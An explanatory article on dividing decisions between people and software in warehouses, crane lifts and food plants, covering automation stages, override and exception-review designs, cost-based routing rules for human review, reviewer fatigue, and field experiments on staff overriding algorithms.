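# Decision support and full automation in warehousing, construction and food processing: accountability, error handling and trust

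## How decisions are divided between people and software

Warehouses, construction sites and food factories use software for decisions that supervisors used to make alone. Some of this software provides decision support, which means it recommends an action and a person can overrule it. Some is fully automated, which means it decides and acts, and no one can change the individual decision before it takes effect. Many workplaces have both, sometimes in the same machine.

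A typical warehouse decision is where to put workers. *Learning to Staff* (Kujanpää, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon sorting halls where ordered products enter at one end and finished packages leave at the other, along parallel lines that each have several stages. A manager watches throughput, queues and the buffers between stages, and moves workers between stages or lines. Workers slow down when the buffer after them is full, because they have nowhere to put finished items, and run out of work when the buffer before them is empty. But each move takes time, since the worker has to walk to another station and adjust to a different task, and clearing one bottleneck can create another. The manager therefore often has to decide whether to move anyone at all.

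On a construction site, someone has to decide whether a crane may lift a load, based on the load's weight, the radius (the horizontal distance between the crane's centre of rotation and the hook), the wind, the ground and who is standing underneath. In a food plant, someone has to decide whether a batch of cooked chicken may leave the building, based on cooking temperatures, metal-detector records and perhaps laboratory tests for bacteria. A poor staffing decision in a warehouse wastes part of a shift, but a bad lift can kill someone in seconds, and releasing an unsafe batch can make people ill far from the plant.

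### Four stages of a decision

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. A single decision contains several functions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

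The crane lift shows why the separation helps. Suppose a crew wants to move 7 tonnes, and the crane's load chart, the maker's table of permitted weights, allows 10 tonnes at a radius of 12 metres and 6 tonnes at 18 metres. Sensors can measure the weight and radius, though it may still take a person to notice that the ground is soft or that a labourer has walked under the hook. A computer can then calculate that the load is 70 per cent of capacity at 12 metres and about 117 per cent at 18. The operator and the lift supervisor may read the percentage and make the decision entirely themselves. The operator then hoists and turns the load, while a load limiter can block movements that would make an overload worse.

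On this crane, the measuring and arithmetic are almost completely automated, the choice to begin is not automated at all, and the action is automated in one direction only, since the limiter can stop a movement but never start one. A single score for "how automated" the crane is would hide these differences. Older descriptions did use a single scale. The best known, from the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, has ten levels, and each higher level means more automation and less human control. With four separate stages, a site can automate the measuring heavily without changing who makes the choice.

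However, the stages affect one another, because the form in which software analyses a problem partly determines whether a person can do anything useful when the decision is made. Kujanpää and colleagues built two kinds of staffing software. One learned from detailed records of worker positions, output rates and buffers, and they acknowledge that people find recommendations from this kind of system difficult to interpret or override. The other was a large language model, a program that reads and writes ordinary text, which worked from summaries like those managers use, at some risk of poorer advice. In simulation, the detailed version raised throughput by 2.4 per cent over a replay of managers' past decisions. This somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because replayed decisions cannot adapt when the simulation diverges from what happened on the day, and the researchers say explicitly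 that it does not show the software beating managers in reality. The language model roughly matched the replayed decisions, but only after considerable training on the task and in a different simulator, so the two results cannot be used to rank the systems. They do illustrate a trade-off between using detailed data and giving advice that people can interpret and override.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, makes a similar point. Before a recommendation appears on the screen, the software has usually determined which data are relevant and drawn inferences from them, so the person who makes the "final" decision is choosing at the end of a chain of automated steps.

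The four-stage model is a good way to lay out who does what, but it may be a poor guide to how people will behave once a system is running. Replying to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want research to move from artificial set-ups towards the problems of real operating environments.

### Four designs

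Designs differ most in the last two stages, choosing and acting. The quickest way to tell them apart is to check what happens when the person in charge is busy.

Decision support includes approval designs, in which nothing happens until a person accepts the system's recommendation, and override designs, in which the recommendation takes effect unless a person changes it. A person overrides the system by replacing its recommendation or decision with another. Under exception review, the system decides most cases and sends only selected ones to a person. Under full automation, the system decides all cases without sending any to a person.

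| Design | Who acts by default | Time the person has | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The person | As long as the process can wait | Nothing happens: staff stay put, the load stays down, the batch stays in store |
| Override | The system | Until the recommendation takes effect | The recommendation takes effect |
| Exception review | The system in most cases, the person in the selected ones | None in ordinary cases; in selected ones, until the deadline, if there is one | Ordinary cases go ahead; a selected case waits or falls to a preset default |
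| Full automation | The system | None before the decision takes effect | The decision takes effect, and people can only correct it afterwards or change the system for next time |

When software must wait for a person's approval, a delay is generally safe for a load resting on the ground, but a chilled batch loses shelf life. Delay can also reduce warehouse throughput. In one of the simulators that Kujanpää and colleagues used, leaving every worker in place put throughput 4.6 per cent below the level achieved by replaying managers' decisions. An off-the-shelf language model with a plain prompt came 3.5 per cent below that level. So in that simulator, a manager who ignored the screen all day would lose slightly less throughput with mediocre software that acts unless overridden than with software that needs approval, however good its advice, and a manager who paid attention would do better than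 either.

The time a person has to review each recommendation also depends on how often the system issues new ones. In 2019 the staffing software at an Amazon warehouse near Seattle updated its recommendations every 15 minutes, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021. A newer Amazon system recalculates about every three minutes, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*. Over a ten-hour shift, the first schedule produces 40 rounds of recommendations and the second produces 200. Both systems can nominally be decision support, but a manager who examined all 200 rounds would have little time for other work.

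A system designed to support human decisions can, in practice, end up making them. The European Union paper defines a human operator as someone who is trained to supervise a system and has enough authority to override it. If that person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the paper treats the decision as equivalent to an automated one. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to presume that the decisions are automated and supervise the system accordingly.

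One of the paper's examples comes from outside the three industries but applies readily to them. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each received. Advisers had the formal power to change a category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. Where managers banned them, the system was in practice fully automated, even though it had been designed to let advisers override it.

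Exception review works only if someone has designed the system to refer exceptions to a person. Without an explicit way to hand a case over, a system may register high uncertainty and carry on regardless, as the European Union paper points out. The paper's model of good practice is a welfare system that alerts an official when income records conflict with the income a claimant has declared. A food plant's software could similarly alert staff when two temperature probes disagree. If the plant has only one probe, and that probe drifts while still giving plausible readings, the software has no conflict to detect and the batch goes through as an ordinary case.

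### Misses and false alarms

Any check on a product or situation can miss a real defect or hazard, or raise a false alarm by flagging a sound product or safe situation. The two errors are linked because most automated checks compute a score and flag whatever scores above a threshold.

A hypothetical X-ray machine gives each tray of chicken a score from 0 to 100 for how much its image looks like bone. Of 10,000 trays, 20 contain a bone fragment. Most of those 20 score high and most clean trays score low, but a thin splinter and a harmless fold in the meat might both score 45. With the rejection threshold at 60, the machine might miss six of the 20 bad trays and reject 40 clean ones. Lowering the threshold to 40 might reduce the misses to one but increase the number of clean trays rejected to 600.

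The numbers are illustrative; the pattern is general. Write *s* for the score and *t* for the threshold:

miss rate = P(*s* < *t* | defect)

false-alarm rate = P(*s* ≥ *t* | sound)

Here P means probability and the bar means "given". Lowering *t* either reduces the first rate or leaves it unchanged. It raises the second if any sound products score between the new threshold and the old one, as some usually do. To reduce both rates at once, the plant needs better information, such as a sharper image or a second sensor, so that the two groups of scores overlap less.

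Staffing software has a similar setting. One of the systems that Kujanpää and colleagues built moves a worker only when the model's probability that the worker should stay put falls below 0.1. This threshold limits costly moves but presumably also prevents some useful ones.

The rarity of defects makes the problem worse for people who check the flagged items. At the lower threshold in the chicken example, 19 of the 619 rejected trays (about 3 per cent) contain bone. A person who rechecks them will find nothing wrong with about 97 in 100, even though the machine is working well.

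Where to set the threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. If *p* is the probability of a defect given everything the check has measured, and rejecting a bad tray avoids the whole cost of a miss, then flagging pays when

*p* × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm)

which rearranges to *p* > (cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss). If a wasted tray costs £3 and a missed fragment costs £30,000 in claims and recalls, the plant should reject any tray with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing bone. The formula assumes that somebody can put a price on a miss. For a broken tooth that is just about possible. For a crushed hand, many people would refuse to try.

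### What makes a decision high-stakes

The stakes of a decision are higher when its possible consequences are more severe, when it is harder to undo, when it affects more people or products, and when there is less time to notice and correct a mistake. These factors do not always occur together, and the three opening examples combine them in quite different ways.

Moving a worker to the wrong station is a mild error that a manager can reverse within minutes, although the walking time is lost. A crane lift involves few people, but an error can kill someone, and the accident may come only a second or two after the first sign of trouble. A food batch may reach thousands of households. It is easy to hold before it leaves the plant, and there are often hours or days to decide whether to do so, but a later recall recovers only what people have not yet eaten.

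Higher stakes don't always call for a person in the loop. An overloaded crane often can't wait for a person's decision the way the batch can, which is a reason to use a limiter that acts by itself. Human judgement can help in unforeseen situations, but only if the operator has enough time to react and controls that make a timely response possible. This condition comes from the European Union paper's discussion of self-driving cars, but it applies equally to crane cabs.

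The number of decisions a mistake affects matters especially with software, because the same program may run at many sites. A mistake in a program that fifty plants share affects all fifty until somebody notices, whereas a supervisor's bad habit affects one shift. The mistake can be hard to notice because each decision may look too trivial to investigate.

The kind of harm also matters. A system can harm goods (spoiled stock, late parcels, wasted labour), bodies (injury, illness, death) or livelihoods (lost pay, shifts or jobs), and one meant to limit harm to goods can end up causing the other two. Bloomberg Businessweek described Amazon algorithms that set productivity targets and flagged employees who missed them, and some workers said a machine could dismiss them with little more than an automated email. In 2021, Washington State regulators fined Amazon over a warehouse in DuPont, where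 they saw a direct connection between the pace of work and injuries. Amazon appealed and said it was changing its productivity-tracking tools to pick up employees' problems better.

Both the evidence and the rules differ by type of harm. A company can run a field experiment on stock orders because it can absorb the financial loss from a wrong order. Overloading cranes at random to see how operators respond would be unethical, so knowledge about bodily harm relies more on accident investigations, engineering analysis and laboratory simulations. Machinery and food-safety rules deal mainly with bodily harm, data-protection and employment law cover decisions about workers, and a firm that orders too much stock is mostly accountable only internally. Guidance written for one kind of harm therefore needs some care when applied to another. For example, the European Union paper covers decisions on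 matters such as benefits, recruitment and credit but excludes robotics, so it applies directly to dismissing a worker but only by analogy to operating a crane.

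## Which decisions to automate and which to send to a person

Exception review needs a rule for choosing which decisions a person checks. Rechecking every tray in a food plant wastes most of the reviewers' time, but with no rechecks the software's errors go uncorrected. The cheapest split between automated and reviewed decisions depends on the cost of each kind of error, the cost of a review and how often the reviewer is wrong.

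### A routing rule for one item

Suppose software gives an item a probability *p* of being defective, and the plant can pass the item, reject it or send it to a reviewer. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *r* the cost of one review. The reviewer makes mistakes too, wrongly clearing a share *m* of defective items and wrongly rejecting a share *f* of sound ones. The expected costs are then:

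pass: *pM*

reject: (1 − *p*)*F*

review: *r* + *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fF*

Comparing the third line with the first shows that review is cheaper than passing when

*p* > (*r* + *fF*) ÷ ((1 − *m*)*M* + *fF*)

and comparing it with the second shows that review is cheaper than rejecting when

*p* < ((1 − *f*)*F* − *r*) ÷ (*mM* + (1 − *f*)*F*)

If the first limit is lower than the second, a person should look at items whose probability falls between them. The software should automatically pass items below the first limit and reject those above the second.

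A hypothetical production line checks trays of chicken for bone. A missed fragment costs £1,000, a wasted tray £2 and a review 50p. The reviewer misses 20 per cent of the bad trays and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones. Review has the lowest expected cost when the probability that a tray contains bone is between 0.6 ÷ 800.1, or about 0.075 per cent, and 1.4 ÷ 201.9, or about 0.69 per cent. Below that range it is cheaper to pass the tray automatically, and above it to reject the tray automatically.

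| Probability of bone | Cost of passing | Cost of rejecting | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | £0.50 | £2.00 | £0.70 | Pass |
| 0.3% | £3.00 | £1.99 | £1.20 | Review |
| 1% | £10.00 | £1.98 | £2.60 | Reject |

The tray in the last row, with a 1 per cent chance of bone, should be thrown away without review, even though a less suspicious tray, with a 0.3 per cent chance, should go to a reviewer. This is because the reviewer would clear a fifth of the bad trays, which costs an average of £2 per tray reviewed, and throwing the tray away costs slightly less. A reviewer who never missed bone would be worth consulting up to a probability of about 74 per cent, but a miss rate of only 5 per cent lowers that limit to 2.7 per cent. So when the goods are cheap and a miss is expensive, the most suspicious items should usually be thrown away without review.

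A worse reviewer narrows the band from both sides. With *m* at 0.5 it runs only from about 0.12 to 0.28 per cent, and above roughly 0.7 it disappears. In general, review pays at some probability only if

*r* < (1 − *m* − *f*) × *MF* ÷ (*M* + *F*)

The fraction on the right is the expected cost of a decision when passing and rejecting are equally bad, about £2 here. A flawless review would save all of it, but this reviewer saves three-quarters, or £1.50, well above the 50p the review costs.

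The rule is a variant of the reject option, which Chow worked out in 1970 for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. (To "reject" here means to decline to decide, not to discard a product.) *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates Chow's result that the program should abstain when the expected cost of its best guess exceeds the cost of abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that if there are two categories, either error costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*, the program abstains for probabilities between *c* and 1 − *c*. The bone-line formulas give the same limits for a reviewer who never errs. If the reviewer does err, the cost of abstaining changes with *p*, but Chow's rule still holds. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it with a cost that can differ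 for every input.

### Wrong probabilities, wrong prices and tired reviewers

The rule assumes that the software's probabilities are calibrated, so that of 1,000 trays scored at 0.3 per cent, about three contain bone. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's optimum requires exact probabilities, which are "impossible in practice". This is a little too pessimistic, because the software only has to put each item on the correct side of a limit. If *c* is 0.2, for example, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

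This is of limited help on the bone line because the limits are fractions of a per cent. Among 10,000 trays, seven or eight should contain bone if the true probability is 0.075 per cent, and five if it is 0.05 per cent. Chance could easily produce either count at either probability, so the plant would need records of far more trays to know whether its lower limit is in the right place. Somebody would also have to open trays that the software had passed. Errors in the software's scores can also cost money. If it understates the risk by a factor of three, a tray that it scores at 0.07 per cent has a 0.21 per cent chance of containing bone. Passing that tray costs £2.10 on average, while a review would have cost £1.02.

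Wrong cost estimates can do more damage. If a missed fragment really costs £10,000, the review band moves to between about 0.0075 and 0.07 per cent and no longer overlaps with the old one, so the plant should have discarded every tray it had been sending to its reviewer.

Franc and colleagues point out that the cost of abstaining can be hard to state when it is in different units from the cost of errors, such as an inspector's minutes and a customer's broken tooth. They describe two alternatives. A firm can limit the average error cost on the items that the software decides, and let it decide as many as possible within that limit. Or it can fix the share of items that the software must decide and minimise the error cost on those. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's, which ranks items by the expected cost of the software's best guess and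 sends those above a cutoff to a person. A plant with enough inspectors to review 3 per cent of its trays therefore doesn't need to specify the cost of a review. It still needs to specify the cost of a miss, or at least the ratio between the two error costs, as *MOBA* (2019) notes of models that cap the share of abstentions.

The ranking also works only if a handover is equally useful for every item, which isn't the case when reviewers make mistakes. On the bone line, a tray with a 5 per cent chance of containing bone has an expected cost of £1.90 if the software rejects it, and a tray with a 0.15 per cent chance has an expected cost of £1.50 if the software passes it. The ranking would therefore send the first tray to the inspector ahead of the second. But reviewing the first would cost more than £10, mostly in missed bone, while reviewing the second would save 60p. Plants with a limited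 number of inspectors should rank trays by how much a review would save.

The third assumption is that reviewers stay equally accurate however much work they get. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, criticise earlier routing methods for this assumption. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50. One case is weak evidence that workload caused the error, but it is well documented that attention declines during long, repetitive work.

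Their own method counts how many items the person has already handled. Sending someone an item now makes that person slightly worse at later items, an effect that *r* does not include. On four collections of images, the method was more accurate than earlier ones when each automated the same share of decisions. However, the human reviewers were simulated. Their accuracy rose during a short warm-up and then declined along an S-shaped curve, in one example from a peak of 100 per cent towards 70 per cent, and did not recover until the next session. The experiment therefore supports taking fatigue into account if people tire in roughly this way, but it did not measure how fast food inspectors tire.

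Reviewer fatigue could have a large effect on the bone line. For a tray with a 0.5 per cent chance of bone, rejection costs £1.99. Sending it to a fresh reviewer who misses 20 per cent of defects costs £1.60, while sending it to a tired one who misses half of them costs £3.10. The tray should therefore go to a reviewer in the morning but be rejected automatically in the late afternoon.

### When the software and the reviewer share evidence

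A reviewer's error rates also depend on what the screen shows. A reviewer who sees only the tray checks it independently. If the screen also shows the software's result, the reviewer has to combine it with their own impression, and both may rest on the same facts. For example, a shift manager might doubt a batch because one temperature probe read low, then take the software's flag as confirmation even though it was based on the same probe.

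*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake. A person estimates an unknown quantity, such as the true core temperature of a batch. The evidence is many independent, noisy cues, of which the person has some, the AI has some, and both have some in common. The precision of a source is one divided by the variance of its error, so it grows with the number of cues. *B* is the precision of the background knowledge that everyone starts with, *H* is that of the person's cues, and *A* is that of the AI's. The overlap *λ* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the software uses eight readings and the manager has seen six of them, *λ* is 0.75.

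An ideal decision-maker would know exactly how the two sources overlap and would take from the AI's advice only what was new. Such a person always adds value in the model: the pair is at least as accurate as either member alone, and a better AI always makes it more accurate. Amin and colleagues compare this ideal with a person who understands how precise each source is but treats them as independent, and so counts the shared cues twice. The expected squared errors are:

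person alone: 1 ÷ (*B* + *H*)

AI alone: 1 ÷ (*B* + *A*)

person who double-counts, with AI advice: 1 ÷ *T* + 2*λA* ÷ *T*², where *T* = *B* + *H* + *A*

The last term is the penalty for overlap. The AI alone does better than this pair once its precision passes an automation threshold:

*A* > [*H* − 2*λB* + √((*H* − 2*λB*)² + 8*λH*(*B* + *H*))] ÷ 4*λ*

Full automation works better than decision support when the AI has so much information that the harm from double-counting evidence both it and the person have outweighs the benefit of evidence only the person has. The more their evidence overlaps, the less information the AI needs for full automation to work better.

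For example, suppose *B* and *H* are both 1 and half of the AI's cues are shared. The threshold is then about 1.41, so the AI has to be about 41 per cent more precise than the person. At a precision of 1.5, just above that, the expected error is 0.500 for the person alone, 0.408 for the double-counting person with advice, 0.400 for the AI alone and 0.385 for the ideal person with advice. Advice reduces the double-counting person's error considerably, but the firm would still do better using the AI alone.

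Overlap also determines whether a weak AI's advice is worth showing to a person. If less than half of the AI's cues are shared, its advice helps even a person who double-counts. With more overlap, the AI makes that person's decisions worse unless its precision exceeds (*B* + *H*)(2*λ* − 1). Once *λ* passes ½ + *H* ÷ 2(*B* + *H*), which is 0.75 in the example, the pair can never outperform both the person and the AI working alone, so the firm should use whichever is more precise.

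The result is theoretical and has not yet been tested on data, and overlap would be difficult to measure in a real workplace. The model also penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, while on the bone line a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. As Amin and colleagues say, its prediction that full automation eventually does better depends on people never learning to discount what they already knew. They recommend training people, designing screens that separate new information from old, and building software to predict what people tend to miss. Listing the readings behind each flag would be an inexpensive first step, since the manager could then see which of her facts are private information.

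However, "always adds value" refers only to accuracy, because the model leaves out the cost of the person's time. In the example, the ideal person reduces the AI's error by less than 4 per cent, which may not be enough to justify a review in a business where reviews cost money.

### Experiments on people working with AI

In earlier experiments, as in the example, people did better with the software's advice than without it, but worse than the software alone. For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

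Each result is given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. The combinations did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), a small effect by the usual conventions. They did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. Most decisions in warehouses, on cranes and in food plants are choices among fixed options, and on tasks of that kind the combinations did worse than the better of the two, with a *g* of −0.27.

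The result depended most on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One research team's experiments show both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. Double-counting, over-reliance or stubbornness could also produce the losses, and the averages can't separate these explanations.

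These figures are a limited guide to routing decisions. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. This resembles having a person approve every case, rather than exception review, in which a person sees only the doubtful ones. Only three of the experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a real loss or a large gain. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and most experiments measured overall accuracy, although a combination that makes more errors in total may be preferable if it makes fewer serious ones. The meta-analysis is fairly good evidence against having a person decide every case when the software is known to be more accurate, but it provides almost no evidence about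 exception review.

In October 2026, the same three researchers reported similar results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People working with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allowed the second comparison, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Leaving out the outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

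This is some evidence that the pattern still holds with newer technology, since the two collections of studies hardly overlap. It is weaker evidence than an independent replication. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers' final checks covered 30 papers at each stage. The researchers also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so the older study may still be the closer match for much of the software in a food plant or crane cab. In the newer study, combinations that divided the work between people and AI did better than those that did not. That is encouraging for exception review, although Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory and say it does not establish cause.

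### Keeping self-interested reports informative

The routing rule, the overlap model and these experiments all hold the evidence fixed, whether software or a person decides. That is reasonable for a probe reading, but people who supply information may change what they report depending on who will act on it. For example, a haulier who has to declare whether a load of chicken stayed cold throughout the journey may want the plant to accept the load even if it didn't.

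*Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) uses game theory to analyse situations of this kind. One party has information and sends a message that nobody can verify and that does not itself affect the sender's payoff. The other party chooses an action. For a share of cases, it can commit to a fixed rule, which Iakovlev interprets as an algorithm, and leave the rest to a human who decides freely after reading the message.

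With full automation, a rule that treats "stayed cold" more favourably will lead every haulier to report that. The plant can design a rule that makes both reports equally attractive, but then hauliers lose nothing whether they tell the truth or report at random, so in the worst case the plant learns no more than if it had never asked.

The possibility of a human decision can make the hauliers' reports informative. Suppose the software slightly favours one report. Hauliers will use both reports only if the human favours the other one by enough to balance this, and a rational human treats the two reports differently only if they carry information. So whenever hauliers use both reports, the reports must carry information. In Iakovlev's simplest example, the software decides half of the cases, and the only balanced outcome is for hauliers with good loads to report "bad" and those with bad loads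 to report "good". The human knows this and reads the reports in reverse. The software has to get some decisions wrong to sustain this arrangement, but the loss from these mistakes shrinks towards zero as its share of cases approaches 100 per cent, as long as some chance of a human decision remains, however small.

In the overlap model, a person is worth keeping only while their own evidence makes the decisions more accurate. Iakovlev gives a different reason for keeping one, which is that other people's reports are more informative when a human might make the decision. This argument depends on strong assumptions. The sender of a report must care only about the decision and always prefer a more favourable one. The human must know how common each situation is, work out how senders behave and respond perfectly, whereas Amin and colleagues assume that people combine evidence badly. The main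 theorem also assumes that the sender could not gain from communicating if the plant made no commitments.

Iakovlev excludes by assumption any outcome in which everyone sends the same message, and acknowledges that the arrangements he studies cannot eliminate such outcomes. This is awkward for food processing, because a plant manager would worry about every haulier ticking "stayed cold". The case for human discretion also depends on judging each system by its worst outcome. Full automation can do better when senders cooperate. In one of Iakovlev's numerical examples, an insurer's payoff is about 0.21 without communication, 0.23 with the best worst-case guarantee and 0.27 under full automation if applicants report truthfully.

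In a plant, the argument applies to declarations by suppliers, drivers or staff, but not to readings from a sealed sensor. The human in Iakovlev's model decides a random share of all cases, not just the doubtful ones that the bone-line routing rule sends to the reviewer. A plant that relies on declarations would therefore have to give its staff some randomly chosen loads to decide, including loads that the software rates as safe.

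## What happens to results when staff may override

Approval and override designs, unlike exception review, let staff decide when to replace the software's recommendation. Overrides tend to improve results when staff have information that the software's data do not contain. For example, a buyer may have heard from a supplier that a part is selling fast, or a packer may see that a box won't close. But people also override out of habit, because they misread the figures or because the alternative is less work, and these overrides tend to make results worse. An experiment that compares results with and without overrides measures the net effect of both kinds, so it can show that a firm loses money from overrides even if some of them draw on useful information.

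### When private information outweighs noise

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, give a condition for when a person's changes make a demand forecast more accurate. Let *ε* be the software's error, meaning its forecast minus true demand, and let *η* be the change that the person makes. The error after the change is *ε* + *η*, and its variance is

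var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2cov(*ε*, *η*)

The term var(*η*) is the extra noise that comes with any review. The covariance is negative if the person tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The changes reduce the variance only if

cov(*ε*, *η*) < −½ var(*η*)

Dividing both sides by the product of the two standard deviations shows that the correlation between *ε* and *η* must be below −½ × sd(*η*) ÷ sd(*ε*).

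If the software's errors have a standard deviation of 20 units and a manager's changes have one of 10, the changes improve the forecasts only when their correlation with the errors is below −0.25. A manager whose changes correlate with the errors at −0.2 has some private information but still makes the forecasts worse. Because smaller changes need less information to help, the same manager could improve the forecasts by making smaller changes in the same direction, with a standard deviation of less than 8.

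A person can also improve forecasts without any private information, by correcting a consistent bias. If the software always forecasts 5 per cent too high, a manager can help by cutting every forecast by 5 per cent, but the software could be programmed to do the same. In the data that Kesavan and colleagues analysed, the average change was only 0.32. The changes added 2,361 to the variance, but their covariance with the software's errors removed 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,770. This suggests that the buyers who made the changes were contributing information rather than just correcting a bias.

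### Two experiments on auto parts

In an earlier experiment, overrides lost money. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, worked with a US retailer of replacement car parts. It is a difficult business to stock for, because most parts fit only one model, demand for each is thin, and customers who need their car will go elsewhere rather than wait. The retailer had built a tool that flagged underperforming parts for removal from particular stores, using local car registrations, weather and sales histories. Its buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices and kept the parts on the shelves, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*

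To test whether the buyers' overrides helped, the retailer followed them in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. It chose the stores separately for each part, so both policies applied to the same part at once. The trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent.

Overrides raised profitability by more than 23 per cent for growth-stage products, which were new to the market. The overall effect was negative because the great majority of parts were in the mature or declining stages, where the tool did better.

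Kesavan and Kushwaha think buyers have an advantage over the tool on new products because the tool has no sales history to analyse, while the buyers have other sources. Dealerships repair cars under warranty with parts they get directly from the manufacturers, so an independent retailer's sales records contain little about which parts of a new model tend to fail. The manufacturers, who also supply the retailer, know what the dealerships have been ordering, and the researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers regularly share this kind of information.

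This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The tool only recommended removals, so every override kept a part on the shelf. A buyer who disliked dropping parts would also have done well when demand was rising and badly when it was falling, even with no special knowledge of the parts.

The 2025 experiment by Kesavan and colleagues makes private information a more convincing explanation. At a spare-parts chain, 24 buyers could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock levels. This raised profit by an average of 4.92 per cent compared with full automation. The gain persisted when the researchers excluded items with no sales, which made up about nine-tenths of the observations.

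When Kesavan and colleagues ranked the 17,476 products by gross margin (unit sales times profit per unit in the previous year), the top tenth accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain from the buyers' changes, and the top fifth for nearly all of it. In two of the lower tenths, the changes significantly reduced profit. Among established products, buyers changed the forecasts for about 80 per cent of items in both the high-margin and low-margin halves, so much of their effort went into products where it did not raise profit.

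Overrides may have lost money in one experiment and made money in the other because people intervened at different points. In the first, a buyer's veto replaced the tool's decision. In the second, the buyer supplied a number and the algorithm still did the calculation. That arrangement also made vending-machine workers more willing to follow advice in Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* But the two auto-parts experiments also differed in the decision and the products involved, and neither randomly assigned buyers to a form of override. The comparison is a reason to try letting staff adjust inputs, but it does not prove that doing so works better.

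Other people's interests can also affect overrides. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues describe an auto-parts retailer whose managers overrode a stocking model in 48 per cent of decisions. They judged that managers had overridden wrongly in 38 per cent of all decisions, so nearly four in five overrides were mistakes. The managers did better with new products and volatile demand. Managers reported that the owners of independent stores seemed more careful with cash and saw the model as a sales ploy, and the managers tended to give in to them. For independent stores, 37 per cent of overrides were to stock less, compared with 7 per cent for company stores. Many of the products left out would probably have sold.

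### Packing boxes at Alibaba

Packers override for different reasons than buyers do, because they have to carry out the recommendation by hand. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied warehouses of the Chinese retail group Alibaba, where packers get instructions from software on which items to put in which box and in what order. The software is designed to fill each box as full as possible. Packers departed from its instructions on 5.8 per cent of packages, and Sun and colleagues found that these departures slowed packing.

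They divide the departures into two types. In an information deviation, the worker finds a better solution by using information that the algorithm lacks. For example, a packer might know that a cushion listed as 40 centimetres thick squashes to half that. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or won't follow the instructions exactly. For example, nine items might fit a box in only one arrangement, and a packer with a queue of orders may use a larger box rather than search for that arrangement.

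Information deviations call for correcting the software's data, such as the cushion's dimensions, while complexity deviations call for instructions that are easy to follow. Complexity deviations aren't always mistakes, because software designed only to save space doesn't account for the packer's time.

Sun and colleagues designed a new algorithm to reduce how often workers switch packages to larger boxes. It uses machine learning to predict which packages workers are likely to switch, then changes the instructions for those packages before the packer sees them. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

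The improvement was useful but limited. About four-fifths of the switches still happened, and the time saving applies only to the targeted packages, so the saving across a whole warehouse would be smaller. Packers in both groups could override, so the experiment compares two sets of instructions and doesn't measure what would happen if packers had to obey.

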